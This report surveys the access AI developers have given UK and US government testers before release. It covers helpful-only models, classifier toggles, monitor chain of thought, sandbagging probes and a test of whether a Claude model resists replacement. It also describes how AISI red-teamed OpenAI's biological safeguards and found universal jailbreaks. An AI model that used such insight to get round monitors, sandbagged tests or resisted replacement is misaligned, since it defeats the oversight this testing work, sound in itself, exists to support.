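# What access AI developers have given government testers before release

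## The forms of access a tester can be given

Since 2023 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have let government bodies test some of those models before public release, a practice called pre-deployment testing. These companies, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two bodies do most of this testing for governments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and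 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This report calls it CAISI regardless of date because most of the testing record is under that name.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI partly makes up for its small size by drawing on other agencies through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). When the taskforce formed in November 2024, the Department of Energy (2024) listed its members as Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. NIST (2026) says that evaluators from across government may join the tests and that the agreements support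 testing in classified environments, so a developer that gives CAISI a model should expect officials from other agencies to use it too.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed, gives the fullest explanation from a testing body of why governments test models. An outsider can check a company's claims about its own product without a stake in the answer. The company gets a second opinion, including specific attacks that its safeguards fail to stop. The government learns about coming capabilities while it can still prepare, and state testers can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. The institute added that the science was too young for its tests to certify any model as safe. NIST's account of the American agreements mentions voluntary product improvements, but also a clear understanding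 in government of what AI can do and of the state of international competition, which is closer to intelligence-gathering than to product safety.

Either way the timing matters. A test that comes after release can only describe something that is already in everyone's hands.

### From the public product to the weights

Access can range from letting a tester type questions into a website to handing over a copy of the model, and most real arrangements lie somewhere between. Each further step lets the tester find out something new but also adds risk for the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven such risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypass of its safety measures, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and access that persists after it should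 have ended. The paper was written with Google's support and covers private evaluators, not government regulators, but a stolen password does the same damage whether a private or a government tester lost it.

To illustrate each form of access, suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network with little human help.

The most limited form of access is the public product that every customer uses. It suits tests of how the finished system behaves with all its safeguards on, and it reveals nothing the developer has not already made public. But it is a poor way to learn what the model can do, because the model may refuse the task, a filter may block it, and rate limits may stop the tester from running it often enough. The product can also change during a test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper on how outsiders could audit AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler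 and colleagues (2026) criticize providers that switch to a weaker or compressed model at busy times without telling anyone.

API access to an unreleased checkpoint is the basic form of pre-deployment testing. An API is an interface through which the tester's programs send inputs to a model on the developer's computers and read the outputs, and a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. This access lets the tester run the break-in exercise before release, while the developer can still act on the result. It also reveals commercially sensitive information, including that the model exists, roughly how good it is and when to expect it, so AISI's staff use code names for each main company and each testing exercise. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer may keep training the model after the test, so the released version may differ slightly from the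 one tested.

Testing through an API also gives the developer access to the test questions, because they pass through its machines. A developer that keeps the questions could, deliberately or not, train its next model on them, and that model's score would then reflect memorization. The AI Security Institute asked for guarantees against logging. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data.

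Testers can be given a model with its classifiers switched off or a helpful-only model, and the two are often confused. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous, and many monitor accounts as well. Switching off the classifiers doesn't change the model, so it will still turn down a request to attack a network if it was trained to refuse such requests. A helpful-only model is a different version without the refusal training. It will try to do what the tester asks, but if the classifiers are still running, they can block its answer.

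Each combination of model and classifiers tests something different. Testing the ordinary model with the classifiers off shows what an attacker would get after evading the filters. Testing a helpful-only model with the classifiers on shows how well the filters work on their own. Testing a helpful-only model with the classifiers off, known as worst-case testing, comes closest to showing what the model could do for someone who had bypassed every safeguard. The AI Security Institute asked for access that would allow all of these tests, with a helpful-only version, the version due for release, and the ability to turn safeguards on and off. Helpful-only results are slightly uncertain because the variant is trained differently from the model customers get, and its abilities may differ slightly.

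Official descriptions often don't specify which form of access testers received. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with "reduced or removed safeguards", which could mean classifiers turned off, a helpful-only model, or both. When a source gives no more detail than that, "safeguards-off access" is the accurate term.

With either form of access, the developer risks misuse of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who asks the helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. A careless evaluator who loses the login could also expose the model to misuse.

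Some forms of access also let testers see what happens between question and answer. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it replies, and ordinary users often cannot see it in full. If the model fails to break into the test network, its chain of thought may show whether it got stuck or decided not to go on. It can also reveal plans that never reach the final answer. Developers have reason to guard this text because a rival could use it to train a competing model. Testers can also be given classifier scores, which show how close each request came to the filter's threshold, while a plain API shows only whether the request got through. A tester can reword a request and see how the score changes, which makes it much faster to find holes. A record of that search would show others how to get past the safeguards, so the developer has to trust the tester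 to keep it safe.

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where z is the logit. Suppose that one step of the break-in depends on the model choosing the right command, and that the model gives that command a probability of 30%. A tester who sees only outputs has to estimate this by sampling, and a hundred samples will give an estimate within about nine percentage points of the true figure. A tester with log-probabilities can get the figure from one query, adding up the logarithms if the command is several tokens long. The gain shrinks on long tasks, where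 a model can succeed by thousands of routes and the probability of any single text means little. The risk for the developer is that log-probabilities can reveal how the model is built, and Charnock and colleagues cite work that used them to reverse-engineer details such as the size of a model's internal layers.

Fine-tuning access lets a tester change the model by training it further on chosen data. The tester can remove refusals, or train the model on solved exercises to see whether it has an ability that prompting did not bring out. Fine-tuning is also the only fair way to test a model that customers will be able to fine-tune. The training can run on the developer's servers, so the tester never holds a copy of the model. Fine-tuning access still lets an outsider build a version that nobody at the company has vetted, and the most effective training data would help an attacker if it leaked.

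Activations are the numbers inside the network as it works on an input. Testers can use them to train a probe, a small detector that learns which internal patterns go with which behaviour. Researchers have used probes to look for signs of lying and of sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. If the model fails the break-in exercise, a probe offers evidence, independent of what the model writes, on whether it was trying. Gradients show how a small change in any part of the network would affect the output. Access to them allows still stronger attacks on the safeguards, but it also makes the model easier to steal. Charnock and colleagues point to research in which outsiders recovered internal parameters, and sometimes weights, from this kind of access.

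A tester who holds the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can do everything above without asking the developer. The developer can't limit requests, log them or take the access back. The tester learns the most this way, but the developer's entire product is at risk, since a thief can run stolen weights without any of the public version's safeguards. To avoid this risk, engineers have proposed the secure enclave, protected hardware that can run a test on a model without either owner seeing the other's secret. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have tried one using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that were not in production.

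### Model, information, time

Charnock and colleagues argue that the single scale used so far, which runs from a website to the model's weights, is not enough. They separate three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and the time a tester gets.

A developer can give testers access to the model itself and information about it. Model access is usually divided into black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internal signals as well) and white-box (the full internals). The information covers training data, the setup of the deployed system, internal test results and safeguards, and the developer can disclose a minimal, substantial or comprehensive amount of each. For internal test results, minimal disclosure is a bare assurance about what the company found, substantial disclosure adds the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure provides the full reports and transcripts.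 Such information can matter as much as deeper access to the model. A tester who knows which tools and prompts worked best for the company's own staff does not need to spend a week rediscovering them, so the AI Security Institute asked for regular technical discussions with developers before and during a test.

From these dimensions Charnock and colleagues build three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It includes checkpoints, helpful-only variants, chain of thought and the ability to switch classifiers on and off, for at least 20 business days.
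- AL2 adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over how the model samples its answers, log-probabilities and classifier responses, with fuller information on how the developer ran its own evaluations. The minimum time is the same.
- AL3 adds activations, gradients and direct access to the classifiers, with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days.

They designed the levels to make the European Union's requirement of "appropriate" access more concrete, and they think developers can provide AL2 today because APIs and confidentiality agreements can contain most of the risk. AL3 was still a goal. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

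Even AL1 is demanding. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A tester with a helpful-only model and the full chain of thought, but only five working days, meets AL1 on model access but falls well short of it on time. More access does not make up for too little time, because a tester with only a week cannot do much with a thousand pages of documentation.

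Authors also use the labels differently. Brundage and colleagues published their paper in the same month and drew on the same earlier research, but they count chain of thought as grey-box. They put helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with source code, training data and internal documents. A few months later, Hurel and colleagues adopted the levels AL1 to AL3 but moved raw chain of thought up a level.

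| Form of access | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | black-box, AL1 | grey-box | AL2 |
| Helpful-only model | black-box, AL1 | outside-the-box | no entry |
| Log-probabilities | grey-box, AL2 | grey-box | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on custom data | grey-box, AL2 | outside-the-box | AL2 |
| Weights | no entry | white-box | AL3 |

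None of these choices is wrong. A helpful-only model is black-box in the sense that the tester sees only outputs, and outside the box in the sense that it is not the product under test. But "the tester had grey-box access" means little unless the reader knows which definition is being used, so it is safer to name the form of access itself.

### Why time and request limits count as access

Testing time is a form of access, like model weights, for a statistical reason. Most dangerous-capability tests look for something the model can do sometimes, so a tester who sees no successes has to ask how high the model's success rate could be without the test detecting it.

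Say the model attempts the break-in ten times and fails ten times. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that succeeds about one time in four could still fail every run in a small test. If every run fails, the tester needs 59 runs to put the 95% upper bound on the success rate below 5%, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is less than 0.05. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 runs. A 5% success rate is still a concern, because an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked can keep trying and should expect to get in after about twenty attempts.

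If a suite has 20 tasks that each take the model two hours, and the request limit allows ten runs at once, then 59 runs of every task make 1,180 runs and take 236 hours, almost ten days of uninterrupted computing. A tester with a one-week window could not finish. Interruptions are also normal. Brundage and colleagues describe "crushingly low rate limits", faults that appear only after hours of running, and very large models whose servers time out. In this case, a developer would improve the result more by doubling the request limit than by adding log-probabilities.

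Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. If a model would succeed in 40% of its attempts but refuses 60% of the time, it scores 16%, and the tester can't tell from the score that its ability is more than twice that. Brundage and colleagues call this refusal contamination. Similarly, if a model never succeeds in ten runs but seven of them ended in refusals, the tester has seen only three genuine failures, which are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. A tester can discard open refusals and run more attempts, but half-hearted answers are harder to spot. Access to the model's chain of thought helps with these, as does access to a helpful-only model, which prevents most of the problem.

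Fifty-nine failures bound the success rate only for the prompts and tools used, and someone with better prompts may do much better. Getting a model to show its full ability, called elicitation, is slow. The AI Security Institute's methods include prompt design, better tools around the model, fine-tuning and breaking the safeguards, and it said it still had a long way to go before it could claim to be close to what a well-motivated attacker might achieve. Under its plan at the time, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Deeper manual work took another week or two, and full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model by hand, could take several weeks. To save time, staff write and review the tests, and even draft the report, before the model arrives, but elicitation can't start until they have the model.

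### How outsiders know what a tester received

The contracts between developers and testers would answer most questions about access, but hardly any are public. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke agreements, with terms that outsiders rarely see, under which developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of a test. The Trump administration did not disclose the details of the American agreements of May 2026, as the newsletter item *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted at the time.

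That leaves four kinds of indirect evidence. The most common is the system card, in which a developer describes a new model and the tests run on it. Developers know exactly what access they granted, but they also decide what to mention and have an interest in looking thorough. Many cards refer to outside testers without naming them. Brundage and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind in particular does this frequently.

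Testers' own reports are usually better on method, since testers have to explain what their results rest on. But a testing body that depends on a company's goodwill to test its next model has reason to be tactful about the last one. In the United States, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported in November 2026, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Evidence that officials and companies give to parliamentary committees is rarer, and it is useful because the people answering did not choose the questions. Press reports sometimes include information that none of the parties would publish, often from anonymous sources.

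*Frontier AI Auditing* summarises the deeper testing arrangements, including those of AISI and CAISI, as of January 2026. It lists API-level testing, some non-public documents, chain of thought, helpful-only variants, one staff interview and private assurances from companies on specific claims. The paper qualifies this list with "to our knowledge", even though several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that test unreleased models.

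The absence of a form of access from a system card doesn't show that the developer refused it. If a card lists a helpful-only model among the access AISI had but doesn't mention log-probabilities, the developer may have refused to provide them. It is just as possible that AISI never asked for them, or that AISI had them and whoever wrote the card saw no reason to mention it. Only a statement from one of the parties that a request was turned down is evidence of a refusal.

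## From the Bletchley promise to the first joint tests, November 2023 to December 2024

The British government obtained its first promise of access before it had an institute to test the models. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), each of them agreed to let a new government task force test their latest models before release. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies without settling the technical details, so his staff then had to work out what it meant. Access could have meant a copy of the weights, a model running on government computers secure enough for classified questions, or just a link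 to a model on the company's own machines.

The government asked for the models' weights, but TIME reported that the companies would not consider it. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government would invite requests from many others, democratic or not. Officials soon realised that the tests they had in mind would work through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it. This press report is the clearest account of a refusal from the period, but it does not name the companies that objected or describe how they did so.

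The government tested models on the companies' servers, where the companies' staff could watch. Some researchers worried that a company that had seen the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. To check whether a model could help make a dangerous virus, testers would ask it about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model that can give detailed advice on the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one.

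The workaround also avoids some refusals, since a model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses should be less likely to refuse questions about harmless ones. But it only works if ability with harmless viruses carries over to dangerous ones, and it can't show whether the model knows a particular secret. As for the no-logging promise, a tester working on someone else's servers has no obvious way to check that the owner is keeping it.

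### The words agreed at Bletchley

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of AI. On the second day a smaller group issued a statement on testing, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reproduces in full. That group consisted of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

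In the testing statement, these participants recognised the importance of governments and AI developers working together to test the next generation of models. Developers accepted a responsibility "to devise and conduct safety testing", and governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely.

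The statement does not commit any company to give anyone a model. It does not specify what form access would take, how long a test would last, which models would count as next-generation, or what would happen if a tester found something alarming. Companies face no penalty for not taking part. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the same day that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, 2023).

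The British position was weaker still. The participants tied the governments' role to models "developed within their countries", and Britain wanted to test models that were mostly American. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. On a strict reading, the US government was responsible for ensuring that someone tested OpenAI's models, with Britain helping as one of the "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Britain could also cite a clause preserving governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models in use in their countries, but that clause does not mention access before release.

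Politicians described a firmer commitment than the testing statement made. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" among "like-minded governments and AI companies", and welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The testing statement does not mention privileged access, so he was either referring to a private understanding or overstating the public one. A week later the government told the House of Commons that it had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Some readers outside government understood it the same way, including the law firm Pinsent Masons, which told clients in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that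 officials would examine the models.

China signed the Declaration but is not named in the testing statement issued the next day. At Bletchley, China agreed with the United States and Britain that advanced AI carries serious risks, but only the "like-minded" group went on to discuss letting governments test it. The trade publication Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* later listed China among the backers of the testing deal, apparently confusing the two documents.

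### The access dispute of spring 2024

On 5 February, three months after the promise, AISI's chair announced in *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) that the institute had started testing leading companies' models before release and had 23 technical researchers on staff. He listed four areas of work (misuse, effects on society, models that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards) but did not name the models.

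Within days, the companies were raising questions that the Bletchley statement had left open. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found faults. The government replied that it would share findings "as appropriate" and expected developers to act on any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. It had no legal power to require them to do so. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

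Hogarth briefly described the institute's first pre-deployment test in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May. He wrote that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, as the Chancellor had announced in the spring Budget, but he did not give the model's name, the developer, the form of access or the result. TIME later reported, citing three unnamed people, that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release. Two of them said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known. Gemini Ultra may be the model the Chancellor referred to, though TIME did not connect the two.

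By then a dispute had begun over AISI's access to models. On 17 April 2024, Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked ministers whether AISI had received access to the new models developers were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). Politico then reported that developers had not given AISI some of their models, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

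The most specific claim of a shortfall came from *Safety first?* (2024), an essay by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the effects of AI on society. It reported that three of the four major developers had "failed to provide the requested pre-release access" for their latest models. The essay cited recent reporting for this and did not name the three. It added that testers who did get access could usually only prompt a model through an API, without seeing its training data.

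Clark's committee was more careful. In its report of 28 May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), it called the reported difficulties "if accurate, a major concern". Computer Weekly quoted the committee's request that the government list:

- the models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them, and what it had found;
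- any changes that developers had made as a result, and any that they had declined to make;
- the models AISI had been unable to get, and why, with the name and justification of any developer that had refused.

MPs did not know the developers' reasons, as the last request shows. The companies had asked how long tests would take and what would happen as a result, and had objected to handing over weights. But nobody gave either concern as a reason for holding back a particular model, so treating them as the explanation would be a guess. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether it had tested every model the companies had promised, and got no reply.

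AISI's progress report from the same month claimed "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. This doesn't contradict the critics, because a company can be in friendly talks with a tester and still release its next model without a test. Neither account is fully reliable, since the Ada Lovelace Institute was relying on press reports and AISI needed the companies' goodwill to get access to the next model. Most likely, some important models were released in early 2024 without a British test, but it isn't clear that any company refused one.

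The list that the committee asked for would have settled the matter, but ministers still would not give that kind of information almost two years later. In January 2026, a minister who was asked which developers had given access to their latest models answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under that policy, outsiders usually learn of a test only if the developer mentions it or AISI publishes results.

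Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in August 2024 that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The release came within weeks of the committee's report, so at least one leading developer was giving access by then.

In the meantime AISI could test publicly available models without anyone's permission. In April it tested such models in four areas: cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and safeguards. It published the results, its first technical ones, in May. In some areas the models gave knowledge that could be used for harm as well as good, and in others they struggled. They were tested with their safeguards on, as they are for any customer, and even basic "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) defeated those safeguards. The models dated from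 early 2024, and later ones are far more capable. AISI used the tests as a baseline for judging new models.

### Written agreements in Washington

In April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' testing bodies. According to AISI, both governments agreed to work "interoperably" on safety testing, standards and research. They also committed to seek similar partnerships with other countries, according to a press account republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Britain announced one with Canada the following month. The memorandum gave neither government a right to companies' models, but teams with compatible methods can divide up a test and compare results. By November AISI had reported several joint exercises with the Americans.

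In August 2024 the US CAISI signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for CAISI to receive "access to major new models from each company" both "prior to and following their public release", according to the announcement as quoted by Silicon UK. NIST added that the agreements covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and that CAISI planned to work with Britain's AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

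This was much firmer than the Bletchley statement because two named companies had agreed with a named government body on access before release. But the announcement did not define "major" or describe the form of access, and both agreements were voluntary. The Trump administration has since renegotiated them.

The words about access after release matter because a model's abilities can grow once it is in public use, and a test finished before launch doesn't cover those changes. AISI's October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, lists events that should prompt a new test: a developer connects the model to web search or other software, offers customers fine-tuning, or lets the model read much longer documents, or outsiders build better tools for running it as an agent.

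AISI had far more money than CAISI, with £100 million in public funding, according to TIME. But CAISI was in the country where most of the companies are, and in October 2024 President Biden directed it, in a national security memorandum, to test new frontier models and work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

### What AISI said a tester needs

*Early lessons* came out a few weeks before the first joint results and is useful for judging them. Besides the helpful-only model, switchable safeguards and technical discussions described earlier, AISI asked for access to a fine-tuning API and for the results of the developer's own tests, so that it could calibrate its own. It called this kind of access "essential" for bringing out a model's full abilities, but didn't say which of these it already had. AISI's request for guarantees against logging came a year after the compromise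 that TIME described, so the promise may not have covered every company.

AISI planned to run its automated, manual and expert tests in three rounds. Surprising results in the first round would lead to the second, and serious findings in the second would lead to the third, which would sometimes add experiments on whether people do better at a harmful task with the model's help. By AISI's estimates, a model that raised concerns in every round would need five to seven weeks of testing if the third round took three weeks and the rounds did not overlap. That is longer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues later set as a minimum.

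Testing in rounds saves effort on harmless models, but a miss in the first round can end the test. Suppose the automated round detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time, and the second round, when it is run, confirms it 90% of the time. Together they catch it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and a more thorough third round cannot recover what the first one missed. AISI acknowledged this, calling it an open question how far the results of a less resource-intensive round can stand in for those of a more intensive one. The obvious remedy is to let weak signals in the first round trigger the second, but that takes more of testers' limited time.

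To gain time, AISI was considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version close enough to the one due for release. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned in May that small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so testers risk a "bait-and-switch", in which they examine one model and the public gets another. AISI agreed that nobody yet knew how to define "sufficiently similar". Testers therefore have to choose between a short look at nearly the final model and a longer look at one that may differ from it in important ways.

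AISI also wanted to keep its full methods secret while telling developers enough for them to trust its results and fix the problems it found. It was still deciding how to report findings that touched on national security.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

On 19 November 2024 the two governments published the results of their first joint evaluation, which tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. The two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" (MLex, 2024) covering biology, cyber-attacks, software development and safeguards, but for biology they published only the American results. Anthropic received the findings before the release and the public saw them four weeks after it, so the institutes could influence the release only in private. According to TIME, AISI often does not disclose whether a company has acted on its findings.

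TIME summarised two findings from the joint tests of a version of Claude, almost certainly this one. The model was better than any other the two institutes had tested at software engineering tasks that might help speed up AI research. Its safeguards could also be "routinely circumvented" through jailbreaking. Both findings concern a 2024 model and are little evidence about the systems of 2026.

The second finding implies that at least part of the evaluation used a version with safeguards, since testers can only get around safeguards that are switched on. Neither TIME nor MLex mentions a helpful-only model or switched-off classifiers for the other tests, so those may have run with or without safeguards. If the biology and cyber tests also ran with safeguards on, refusals could have lowered the scores, and the testers would have had to rely on jailbreaks and harmless substitute tasks to measure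 what the model could do.

The two institutes' second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December, according to the AI Security Institute. OpenAI confirmed in its launch documents that AISI had tested the model before release. By the end of the year, both companies that had signed with CAISI in August had put a model through a joint test.

The AI Safety Institute reported in its first-year review, published a few days before the Claude results, that it had evaluated 16 models. It repeated that its tests were not safety certificates, and said it could not publish all its results because they often contained sensitive material. TIME counted at least three frontier models that the institute had tested before launch, so many of the 16 may already have been public. Irving told TIME that more confidence would take far more resources, and that at the current level of access only the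 companies could run some of the experiments.

AISI, for example, lacked the access, infrastructure and expertise to examine model weights for dangers, but Irving said it would ask for them again, "more intensely", if it came to need them. He said AISI had not pushed harder so far because it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, a concern that was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The new Labour government had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and the first-year review reported plans to put the institute on a statutory footing. Neither had become law by the end of 2024.

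## Models without refusals and inside information on safeguards, 2025

The binding rules that Labour had promised were delayed further in 2025, so every test that year still needed the developer's consent. TIME noted in August that ministers had reportedly delayed the rules to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. OpenAI and Anthropic still gave government testers more access than any earlier public account describes, including to models without refusals, unfinished versions of their filters, and internal documents on how the filters worked.

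By September both institutes had dropped "Safety" from their names, and CAISI's brief had changed too. In 2024 NIST had presented the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to advance safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A year later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says, President Trump had told CAISI to work with American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including hackers. An August 2025 update to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), a news item from the AI auditing firm BABL AI, also lists American leadership in standards and innovation among CAISI's aims, and says CAISI still covers cyber and biological risks. This brief gives CAISI more reason to help a company fix its product than to warn the public about it.

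In September, AISI described its two purposes as informing governments about AI's risks and helping leading developers make their systems more secure. But it kept working on older safety questions under its new name, and that month it tested whether a Claude model would resist being replaced.

### OpenAI's biological safeguards

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. Almost all the detail about access comes from these two companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published the same day, confirmed that both companies had given the institute in-depth access, "including non-public tooling and safeguard details", but did not list what it had received. NIST followed 13 days later with a short notice that referred readers to the companies' posts.

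In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm, but that it would take precautions as if it could. Because OpenAI was treating the model as dangerous, its case for release depended on its safeguards, and outsiders could help most by trying to get past them.

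ChatGPT Agent had several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation touched on biology, and if it did, a second model, the reasoning monitor, checked whether the answer was safe to show. OpenAI could also ban accounts. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of what it should have in a set of deliberately hard examples.

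AISI began attacking these layers in May. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- helpful-only models "with certain guardrails removed"
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the safety monitor
- test setups in which OpenAI had switched off selected safeguards, including the system that bans accounts

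The monitor's chain of thought was probably the most useful item for finding weaknesses in the safeguards. AISI could read why the monitor had flagged something or let it through and adjust the next attempt, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that the system blocked an answer. Switching off account bans let testers send hundreds of suspicious requests without repeatedly losing their accounts.

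Helpful-only models let testers examine the filters separately from the model's refusals. They also help testers measure what a jailbreak achieves. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse as well as unlocking them, so comparing a jailbroken answer with the helpful-only model's answer shows how much dangerous ability an attacker would gain. OpenAI's post does not say whether AISI could also read the reasoning of ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 themselves.

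In each round, AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The teams started with an older model, o3, and earlier safeguards, and met about once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5, its next main model, in August. By July, after four rounds, OpenAI had counted seven universal jailbreaks (single methods that work on many harmful requests) that also succeeded against early versions of ChatGPT Agent. It says it patched all seven.

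By August, AISI had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. AISI also found configuration mistakes in the product that let harmful material in or out unchecked, and OpenAI fixed them.

Private testers also worked on ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. Sixteen specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety used a pre-release version of the ordinary web interface and made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. The comparison with AISI fits OpenAI's view that inside information makes testers more productive, but it is loose because AISI started on weaker safeguards and tested for about three months.

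As OpenAI stresses, real attackers would not have this help. Inside information makes vulnerabilities easier to find, but attackers without it could still find the same ones through luck or persistence. OpenAI also reports AISI's view that the safeguards were much stronger by the end. By then, developing a new universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before they succeeded.

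The argument about bans is weaker than the rest. AISI tested with bans switched off, so its attacks didn't show whether bans would have stopped it. OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and its reviewers banned the accounts involved. But an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts would be harder to catch.

According to the system card, OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI early access to prototypes and also supplied the biological risk queries they used to attack the models. Using these queries helped everyone agree on what counted as a successful attack, but testers who kept to the list could not discover anything OpenAI had left off it.

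### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

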